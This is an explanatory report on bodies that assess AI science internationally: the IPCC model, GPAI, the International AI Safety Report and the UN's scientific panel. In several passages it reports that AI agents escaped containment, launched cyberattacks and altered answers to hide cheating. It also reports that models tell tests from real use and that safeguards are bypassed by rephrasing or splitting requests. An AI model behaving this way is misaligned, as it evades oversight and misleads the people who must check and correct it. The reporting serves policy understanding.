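# An IPCC for AI: proposals and bodies for international scientific assessment of artificial intelligence

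## What would an IPCC for AI do, and who has asked for one?

An "IPCC for AI" means an international body that would gather the evidence about artificial intelligence and tell governments what researchers know, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. It would carry out scientific assessments, in which appointed experts review existing research to inform decisions but do no new research. Canada and France proposed such a body in 2018. Researchers, technology executives and political leaders revived the idea in 2023, after chatbots had made AI a pressing political subject.

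Two assessment efforts now exist. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) issued its first report in time for a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Both draw in some way on the IPCC, but few of those who invoke the IPCC have wanted to copy every part of it.

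### How the IPCC produces a report

Governments, the IPCC's observer organisations and its Bureau (the officers whom the member governments elect) nominate experts for a scoping meeting, which drafts a report's outline. The member governments then decide whether to go ahead, and agree on the report's scope, schedule and budget. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), governments and observer organisations also list possible authors, but the Bureau of the relevant working group chooses them. It can add people it knows through their publications, and it has to aim for a mix of views, regions, genders and previous IPCC experience. Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written?* explains that the hundreds of authors volunteer their time and that their reports contain no recommendations. The IPCC calls this "policy-relevant but policy-neutral", meaning that authors describe evidence and options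 and leave the choice to governments.

The authors write a first draft from the published literature. They prioritize peer-reviewed work, though the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* also allows reports from governments and industry if the authors check their quality. Outside experts then comment, normally for eight weeks. The authors revise the draft and write a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, a short account of the main findings. Governments and experts review both documents for at least another eight weeks. Each chapter has two or more review editors, who make sure the authors take every comment into account. The authors answer each comment on the two drafts in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and answers (IPCC 2024). Governments comment in writing on the summary once more before they meet.

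Key findings carry calibrated terms, such as "high confidence", which reflect the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement in the literature. When competing scientific views have substantial support, the authors have to identify them and give the arguments.

In the last step, government delegates meet in a plenary session to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. They must agree every sentence with the scientists who drafted it, who ensure that any change stays consistent with the underlying report. Governments only "accept" that longer report, which means they endorse it as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating the text. They go section by section through the Synthesis Report, which integrates the volumes of a cycle, and "adopt" it. The IPCC (2024) argues that approval makes the summary clearer and that government endorsement underpins the report's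 authority.

The IPCC process is slow, and full assessments appear every five to seven years, as EnviroNews Nigeria reports. The current cycle, the seventh, began in July 2023, and the IPCC plans to release its Synthesis Report by late 2029. Governments also control the calendar. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* covers a session in Peru where the delegation of Antigua and Barbuda pointed out that agreeing a timeline is usually a formality. But in this cycle, a session in Ethiopia in October 2026 was the sixth in a row at which countries failed to settle both the budget and the publication dates. In early December they agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the decision on dates again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

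### The Canada-France panel and the Global Partnership on AI

On 7 June 2018 Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called for an "international study group" on AI. They wanted the group to become a global reference point for research results and good practice (Government of Canada, *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). That December the two governments announced a mandate for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence.

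The panel was to write reports and assessments at its members' request. The mandate that the Government of Canada published covered scientific advances, economic change, human rights, society, geopolitics and cultural diversity. Its sample themes included data privacy and the future of work, but not catastrophic accidents or misuse. The mandate contained no method for choosing the experts.

Unlike the IPCC, it also had a mission to "support and guide" the responsible adoption of AI. In May 2019 ministers from the two countries published a draft declaration that would commit participants to shared values, including human rights, democratic institutions and innovation. They planned a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and a yearly plenary of experts. The plan mixed assessment with advocacy for a particular way of using the technology. *Nature* seems to have read it that way,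 since *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019) described a committee to advise on ethics and urged that it be protected from undue influence.

Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union expressed interest, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). Together with the founders, Canada and France, they included every member of the G7 group of large democracies except the United States. The Trump administration objected that focusing too much on regulation would hamper American innovation.

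G7 leaders acknowledged the project under a new name, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), at their Biarritz summit in August 2019, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The United States joined in May 2020, after negotiations and changes to the group's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that American negotiators had worked to make clear that "it would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body" (*US Joins International AI Panel*, Manufacturing Business Technology). As a second reason for joining, he presented the partnership as a check on the Chinese approach to AI, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020).

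It is unclear how much effect the American objection had. The 2018 mandate had already given the panel no power to set standards, and the new name came nine months before the United States joined. The planned work did change, however. Fourteen countries and the EU founded GPAI on 15 June 2020 with four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. In the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they promised "cutting-edge research and applied activities", with the response to COVID-19 as an early subject. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the intergovernmental body that hosted the secretariat, spoke of research and pilot projects (OECD (2020)), neither of which an IPCC carries out.

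The hosting arrangement later led to GPAI's integration into the OECD. The agreement between Canada, France and the OECD was due to end in December 2023, and members spent that year negotiating a replacement (OECD, 2024). At a summit in New Delhi on 3-4 July 2024, they chose to merge GPAI with the OECD's AI work instead. The merged partnership began with 44 countries (OECD, 2024). Under GPAI's declaration (2024), it kept the GPAI brand, put OECD and GPAI members "on equal footing", and was based on the OECD's recommendation on AI. A council of ministers, with representatives of business and civil society, now gives it strategic direction (OECD, *About our work, partnerships and governance*).

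### The proposals of 2023

In July 2023, eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities proposed a Commission on Frontier AI ("frontier" means the most advanced systems). One of the researchers was Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the Safety Report. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) would have the commission study how AI could serve sustainable development, how regulation affects innovation, who receives the benefits, and which capabilities could do harm as well as good. A separate governance organisation would handle standards and monitor compliance, and a separate project would conduct safety research.

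They argued for the commission because some risks may need international action before they materialise, and because experts disagreed about the most basic questions, including whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues drew a similar lesson from climate change, that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step toward collective action. Their 2024 paper, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, was led from two think tanks, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

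Ho and colleagues warned that the commission they proposed might have too little research to assess. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. The commission might therefore have to stimulate research through conferences and published research agendas, and first write a common conceptual framework, as the UN-backed biodiversity panel IPBES had done. They also worried about politics. If the commission followed the IPCC, states would nominate the experts, but AI has no discipline as robust as climate science to buffer them against political interests. Wide representation would add legitimacy but could make consensus harder to reach. They concluded that the aim was worthwhile but that a broadly representative commission "may not be able to build scientific consensus effectively", and that the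 pace of change might call for nimbler and less institutionalised panels.

In the *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, praised the IPCC and asked for "a similar body for AI" that would cover both risks and benefits. It would include scientists, technology companies and independent experts, and its purpose would be a "fast and globally coordinated response". She spent a few sentences on the idea and did not say who would pick the experts or what the body should stay out of.

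Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, set out a more developed proposal in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, published in the Financial Times on 19 October 2023. They argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI is and how fast it is developing, and needed that understanding before they regulated. Their proposed International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) would report on which models exist, what they can do, who has deployed them and where they might be in three years. It would do no primary research and make no policy proposals, and computer scientists would run it "rather than political appointees or diplomats".

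Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment published a summary of the design, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). Its seven signatories were Suleyman, Schmidt, Carnegie's president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Ian Bremmer, Jason Matheny, Philip Zelikow and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They limited the panel to safety and security, which they called the most urgent challenge, and left other issues to other forums. The panel would have no regulatory authority. They wanted it free of commercial bias, although two of the seven ran companies whose products it would assess. They listed funding, governance and ways of keeping politics out as matters for further discussion.

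Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed a "truly global expert panel" in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), which he gave on 26 October, a week before hosting the Bletchley summit. He cited the IPCC as an inspiration. The countries and organisations attending the summit would nominate the panel's members, and the panel would publish a State of AI Science report.

### Where the proposals differ

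| Proposal | What it would assess | Who would choose the experts | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Panel on AI, 2018-19 | Nearly all effects of AI | Not specified | No stated exclusions |
| Commission on Frontier AI, July 2023 | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Open; states would nominate under the IPCC model | Standards, compliance monitoring, safety research |
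| Von der Leyen's "similar body", September 2023 | Risks and benefits | Not specified | Not specified |
| International Panel on AI Safety, October 2023 | Capabilities, their likely course, safety and security risks | Not specified; scientists would lead | Primary research, regulation, other AI issues |
| Sunak's expert panel, October 2023 | The state of AI science, with a focus on risks | Countries and organisations at the summit | Testing of models |

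A narrow scope is practical because a small panel can cover safety more often and in more depth than it can cover everything. But it offers less to governments whose main worry is that they will have no access to AI at all. Ho and colleagues put development and the distribution of benefits on their commission's agenda, and a body that wants members well beyond the countries building frontier systems probably has to do the same.

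The proposals keep little of the control that governments have over the IPCC. Those governments set the scope of reports, nominate authors and approve the summary. Sunak kept nomination by governments. Suleyman and Schmidt kept the name and the ban on primary research but wanted to exclude diplomats. Only Ho and colleagues raised line-by-line approval, as an option if legitimacy were the primary concern. Most of the proposals drew on the IPCC's authority but left out the step in which governments commit themselves to the text. Whether an AI body needs that step is disputed.

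The proposals also differ on whether reviewing published research is enough. Companies hold much of the best evidence about AI, and a literature review can't establish which models a firm has deployed and where. Suleyman and Schmidt therefore wanted companies to report to the panel, which would use public information where they refused. Suleyman and colleagues added that the panel should protect corporate secrets, so that firms would share details, and help to produce new measures of AI progress where none existed. The panel would then be monitoring AI as well as synthesizing research. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it would avoid conflicts of interest by staying out of primary research, because whoever designs a benchmark has a stake in the results.

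Under Sunak's plan, a new AI Safety Institute inside the British government would test models, using the privileged access that companies had granted the UK, and the international panel would write the report. At Bletchley Park a week later, Sunak announced in the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the countries present had agreed to nominate experts for the panel and that Bengio had agreed to chair the report's first edition.

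## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what has it found?

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The countries there agreed to support what the British government called a "State of the Science" report, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, agreed to chair it. The report was to summarise existing research on the risks of frontier AI and identify priorities for further research, but make no policy recommendations. It has since grown into a series, with an interim report, two full editions and two shorter updates. Bengio has chaired every edition.

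The summit's joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, emphasised risks from frontier AI, including misuse, cybersecurity and problems of control. It also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. The 2024 and 2025 editions covered much of this wider group, but the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) left most of it out. All editions cover only general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. Examples include the models behind chatbots and agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight).

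### How an edition is made

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio, the lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and the chapter leads. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate".

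Governments have formal input into the report through its advisory panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Nominees don't have to be civil servants. In 2025 the American member came from the Department of Commerce, but the Japanese member worked for Sony and many others were academics. Members give "technical feedback only", so they can point out errors and omissions but can't insist on a change. The writers have full discretion over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it.

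Governments do not approve the report's text, whereas IPCC delegates approve the summaries of IPCC reports. Press releases describe the series as "backed by" more than 30 countries and organisations, but this means they nominated someone to comment on a draft. Each edition has a disclaimer separating its contents from the views of the governments that supported it.

The interim report contains the clearest record of dissent. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) explains that the chair and secretariat tried to reach consensus among panel members, then let those who still disagreed state their views in a final section. Only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland did so. He found the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would think the outlook bleak whatever they did. He also asked for more on regulation and on the effects of generative AI on education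 and democracy, and he called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no such section, although both editions acknowledge in general terms that contributors disagree.

The UK government commissioned the series and provides its operational support, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and also has staff at Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. Bengio has written that the government agreed to the scientists' complete independence, which was important to him. This arrangement probably makes the reports quick to produce, but it also makes the series dependent on one government's goodwill.

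### The editions

In May 2024, six months after Bletchley, 75 experts published the interim report for a summit in Seoul. They found the future of general-purpose AI "remarkably uncertain". Bengio had kept companies out of the process to avoid conflicts of interest. Afterwards he invited them to submit evidence, because they were driving most of the advances and doing much of the research on risk. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the next edition, and OpenAI joined them in 2026.

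The first full report appeared in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) credits 96 experts, who finished writing on 5 December 2024. After that but before publication, OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, that included a breakthrough in abstract reasoning that Bengio and many others had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

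Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not capture the pace of change, so they introduced Key Updates, short reports on particular developments. The first came out on 15 October 2025 and the second on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

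*First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered the new "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. By August 2025 the best models answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts in over 100 fields, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management.

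More than 100 experts contributed to the second full report, published in February 2026 before a summit in India. After consulting widely, Bengio and colleagues narrowed its focus to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel's work. They added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios for 2030 from the OECD.

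### What the 2026 edition found

The edition has three main chapters, on capabilities, risks and risk management, and draws on evidence published before December 2025.

In the first chapter, Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "jagged". Leading systems solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored over 80% on a test of graduate-level science, yet struggled to count objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in a long task. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. Some studies found that AI assistance made software developers 20-30% faster at certain tasks, while another found that it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex work, even though they believed it was helping.

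The International AI Safety Report does not settle on a single forecast. The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 range from stagnation to accelerating progress. In a pilot study, forecasters with expertise in AI gave a median 20% chance that the field would make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. Skilled generalist forecasters put the chance at 8%.

The chapter on risks has three categories:

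- **Malicious use.** In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-associated groups were using AI in cyberattacks, but it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
- **Malfunctions.** Systems still fabricated information and wrote flawed code. Models had also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a test might miss a dangerous capability.
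- **Systemic risks.** These arise from widespread use. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. The writers found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most of the commitments are voluntary. Technical safeguards had become harder to defeat, but users could still sometimes obtain harmful material by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The International AI Safety Report therefore favoured several layers of protection over reliance on any one. Developers also can't recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download, after releasing it.

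### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while the research is still incomplete, a problem Bengio called the "evidence dilemma" in the 2025 edition. If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk. The o3 results were a small example, because the experts' assessment was already partly out of date by the time it was published.

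The interim report had leaned more towards early action. In it, Bengio concluded that the precautionary principle implied "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to devote resources to understanding and addressing the risks. The later wording sets out the drawbacks on both sides and leaves governments to weigh them. The UN Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, identified the same problem in its preliminary report of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

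Bengio described two ways companies and governments were trying to reduce the dilemma. Some frameworks set triggers in advance, so that specific safeguards take effect when new evidence of a risk emerges. Others require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. A trigger only works if tests detect the danger in time, which is less likely given the 2026 finding that models increasingly recognise tests. Requiring evidence before release at least makes the developer bear the consequences when evidence is missing, but it has the same problem with tests.

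### One finding through the editions

The progress of AI agents shows how quickly the series has had to revise its account.

| Edition | What the writers reported about agents |
|---|---|
| Bengio, interim report, May 2024 | "Only very limited capabilities" |
| Bengio, first full report, January 2025 | Leading models completed nearly 40% of 77 tasks, about as many as people who had 30 minutes for each |
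| Bengio and colleagues, first Key Update, October 2025 | Tasks that agents completed half the time had grown from 18 minutes to over 2 hours in a year |
| Bengio and colleagues, second full report, February 2026 | Just over 2 hours at a 50% success rate, and about half an hour at 80% |

The times in the last two rows measure how long a task would take a human professional, regardless of how long the agent takes. They depend heavily on the success rate required. The first Key Update highlighted the two-hour figure, and the 2026 edition highlighted the half-hour one. The later figure is lower because it uses a stricter success rate, not because the agents had got worse.

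Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of tasks AI agents could complete with 80% success had doubled roughly every seven months. If that continued, agents would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. They cautioned that the test tasks lacked the incomplete information and coordination problems of real software work, and that many employers would need better than 80% reliability.

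If the two-hour figure also doubled every seven months, it would reach roughly a working day by late 2026. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Progress seems to have been at least as fast as that trend, so anyone who relies on the February numbers will underestimate current systems.

The assessment of loss of control has changed much less between editions. The reports use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In 2024 Bengio said the risk from existing systems appeared negligible. Both full reports found that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, though the 2026 report added that systems were improving in relevant areas.

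Bengio's own account became much more alarming later that year. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published on 23 September 2026, he described agents from leading companies that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. These are among the abilities the writers had been watching for, so the February assessment needs revisiting, although escaping containment is not the same as permanently escaping human control.

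### Reception

There is evidence that several governments endorse the series, but it is much harder to show that it has changed a law or a government decision. Ministers from Britain and South Korea wrote forewords to the interim report, British and French ministers to the 2025 edition, and British and Indian ministers to the 2026 edition. Australia's industry department publishes the reports on its website, and in *Second key update* (2025) it named four Australian organisations that had contributed.

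The United States withheld its support in 2026. It is the only country with a nominee on the 2025 panel that is missing from the 2026 list. Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether American officials objected to the contents or were withdrawing from international commitments, as the administration was doing elsewhere. The decision had little practical effect, since publication did not need government approval and the large American AI companies still reviewed the draft, but the country with most of the leading developers no longer supported the assessment.

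Roel Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full report, is the most developed published criticism considered here. Dobbe welcomed much of the report's analysis but objected to its focus on technical ways of reducing risk. He drew on system safety, a field that studies how accidents arise from technology, people and organisations together. On this view, reliability and safety are different, because a model can work exactly as its designers intended and still contribute to harm in a badly run hospital or welfare office.

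The third chapter of the 2025 edition was titled "Technical approaches to risk management". In 2026 Bengio and colleagues dropped "technical" from the title and added sections on institutional challenges and on making society more resilient. These changes partly meet Dobbe's objection. Bengio and colleagues also list him among their informal reviewers, although it is unclear whether his paper prompted the changes.

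Seoighe's complaint about tone relates to a broader worry that the series gives too much weight to speculative risks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, but consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for others. They reply that an assessment is most useful where scientific understanding is thinnest. They have moved further from their critics by dropping bias and privacy violations as subjects in the 2026 edition, after the 2025 edition listed both among harms that were "already well established". That choice is reasonable if another body covers them properly, which the writers expect the UN Panel to do.

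Coverage of poorer countries has also varied between editions. After the interim report, Bengio said the global "AI divide" needed more detail, and the 2025 edition had a section on the concentration of AI research in a few Western countries and China. The 2026 edition has no such section, but it reports that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In his foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called fair access to computing power and data essential, which suggests that India wanted more coverage of the subject than a report on frontier risks would include.

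The writers still describe evidence without recommending policy, which they leave to governments. Seoighe had asked them to cover the range of regulatory approaches, which they could do without endorsing any. In the 2025 edition, they chose not to discuss how regulation might affect the speed of AI development. The 2026 edition has more on emerging legal requirements, and each section sets out challenges for policymakers.

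Bengio is less restrained, and used his Security Council speech to call for immediate action. The disclaimers distinguish his opinions from the report's contents, but he has ultimate responsibility for those contents, and a government that dislikes his advocacy may trust the assessment less.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Safety Report identifies gaps in the evidence but does not set out a programme to fill them. More than 100 participants from 11 countries took on that task at a conference in Singapore in April 2025, which Bengio helped to organise. They included researchers from American and Chinese universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), built on the first full edition of the Safety Report.

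The participants grouped the priorities into three areas. Research on assessment would find better ways to measure what AI systems can do and how much harm they might cause. Research on development would aim to make systems trustworthy from the start, by specifying what they should do and training them to do it. Research on control would cover monitoring systems after release and intervening when they misbehave. The participants argued that rival companies and countries could share some of this work because they have a common interest in it.

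The document did not commit any government or company to fund the research. The Safety Report's second Key Update and 2026 edition later reviewed the evidence in similar areas. Nine months later, the assessment problem that had brought the participants together was still unsolved. Bengio and colleagues found that a system's performance in pre-release tests did not reliably predict its usefulness or risks in the real world.

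## How did the UN create a scientific panel on AI, and what has it done so far?

The UN Panel began as a recommendation by the High-Level Advisory Body on AI (HLAB), a temporary expert group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. Its interim report that December listed regular expert assessment of AI's direction among the functions international governance needed. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, followed in September 2024 and proposed a scientific panel and a global policy dialogue, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. HLAB wanted the panel to publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests of research on how AI could serve sustainable development, and extra reports when new issues emerged.

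Some researchers doubted that one organisation could do all this well. A month before HLAB finished, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) favoured a second report, quicker and more technical than the UN's, on the risks of advanced AI. It warned that if the UN led both, the second report might lose its speed, focus and independence. The Safety Report and the UN's work stayed separate.

On 22 September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation, in which they committed to create the panel and the dialogue. They still had to decide who would choose the experts and how much governments could influence them.

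### What governments bargained over

Costa Rica and Spain led the eight-month negotiations. Governments invited civil society, academics and companies to only two sessions of a couple of hours each, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger*.

Tony Oweke negotiated for the Group of 77 and China (the G77), a bloc of 134 developing countries. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and play a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the experts from large technology companies and from UN agencies competing for money and mandates.

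Costa Rica and Spain issued the first version of the resolution, the zero draft, on 19 March 2025. It proposed a panel with two tiers, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The Secretary-General would appoint a 20-member expert committee to oversee all the panel's work, and the General Assembly would elect a 40-member advisory committee to contribute to it.

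The first revision (Rev1), of 15 May, proposed a single panel of 40 members and a new Plenary on AI, made up of member states. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* explains that the plenary would meet twice a year, comment on the panel's work and elect half of the committee that chose the panel's members. This was the closest the drafts came to the IPCC's structure, although the plenary would not have approved the panel's reports.

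By June, negotiators had dropped the plenary from the draft. Under the second revision (Rev2) of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, the panel would instead hear governments' views once a year, at a session of the Assembly. Negotiators also restricted the panel to non-military AI, and encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest but did not require it.

Neither the G77 nor civil society groups liked this version. The G77 said it could not support the draft, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). The G77 wanted member states to lead and developing countries to get more help shaping their own AI policies and laws. Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in technology policy, thought states already had too much control over the appointments.

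The fourth revision (Rev4) of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, dated 17 July, made disclosure compulsory and raised the number of Assembly sessions to as many as two a year. It also added passages on capacity-building, which means helping countries develop the skills, computing power and institutions to use AI. Governments settled the final text in August.

| Text (2025) | Who would choose the experts | Regular channel for governments | Planned statement on AI governance |
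|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General for 20 experts, General Assembly for 40 advisers | Annual dialogue | Summary by the dialogue's co-chairs |
| Rev1, 15 May | A committee, half elected by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General | Plenary on AI, twice a year | Declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Rev2, June | Assembly, from the Secretary-General's closed list | One Assembly session a year | Chapter in the review of the Compact |
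| Rev4, 17 July | Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Up to two Assembly sessions a year | Negotiated declaration |
| Final text, 26 August | As in Rev4, with "due consideration" for states' nominations | Up to two Assembly sessions a year | Consultations to agree "common understandings" |

The richer countries won the main argument, so no body of governments directs the UN Panel or approves its reports. The G77 gained the passages on capacity-building and some weight for governments' nominations. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence. Iraq, speaking for the G77, said the bloc had been flexible but had not given up its core priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

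### The resolution and the appointments

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. Under its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

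The panel has to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, based on existing research. It also issues thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary, in place of the quarterly digests that HLAB proposed. The Secretary-General has to provide staff support within existing resources, although governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions if these are public. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the arrangement when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, during the session that opens in September 2027.

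The panel is not allowed to assess AI for military purposes. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) pointed out that this leaves unclear how the panel should treat dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. The panel has since interpreted the exclusion as covering military-related chemical and biological misuse, but its first report discusses the danger that private individuals could misuse AI in biotechnology.

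Governments did not tell the panel how to write its reports or settle disagreements. Oweke attributes this to "political expediency", since governments could not agree on detailed principles. The UN Panel has to write these rules itself, whereas IPCC members decide theirs in their plenary.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied during an open call in autumn 2025. Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men. They hold 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States, as IISD reported.

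The Assembly usually makes such appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026, countries approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United States objected to the panel itself, although it had let the resolution pass by consensus six months earlier.

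Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Ukraine's delegate said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a managing role at a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Britain did not object to any member but urged the panel to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement.

### How the members wrote the preliminary report

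The members first met on 3 March 2026. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The Global Dialogue was four months away, so they decided to write a preliminary report and leave the first comprehensive one until 2027.

Bengio described the process to the General Assembly in June, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026). The members divided into seven working groups, on subjects ranging from the science of AI to child safety, and each member could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. All 40 members also met online each week. In April they gathered in Madrid, with less than three months left, and set up a smaller group to make urgent editorial decisions. Ressa later said they wrote the report "in about a month and a half".

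Bengio did not mention any outside review of the drafts, though he said the panel might later set up a way to consult experts and others beyond its membership. The UN Panel seems to have gained some of its speed by leaving out the months of outside review that IPCC reports go through.

The members published the report on 1 July 2026 as a "broad consensus", meaning that they broadly agree with the findings but no member has to endorse every point. Ressa told the Assembly that the need for agreement had pushed the members towards the centre, and that governments should treat the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This is plausible for the risks she had in mind, but a consensus rule can also remove optimistic claims that some members wanted to include.

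### What the preliminary report found

The main warning in the *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The full text has figures up to about May 2026. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, the expert-written test that the Safety Report also tracks, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, which could use tools during the test.

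The members were more worried that outsiders can check so little. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The members found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. They called agents a "step change" for governance, because institutions that oversee software with a human in the loop are not suited to systems that act by themselves.

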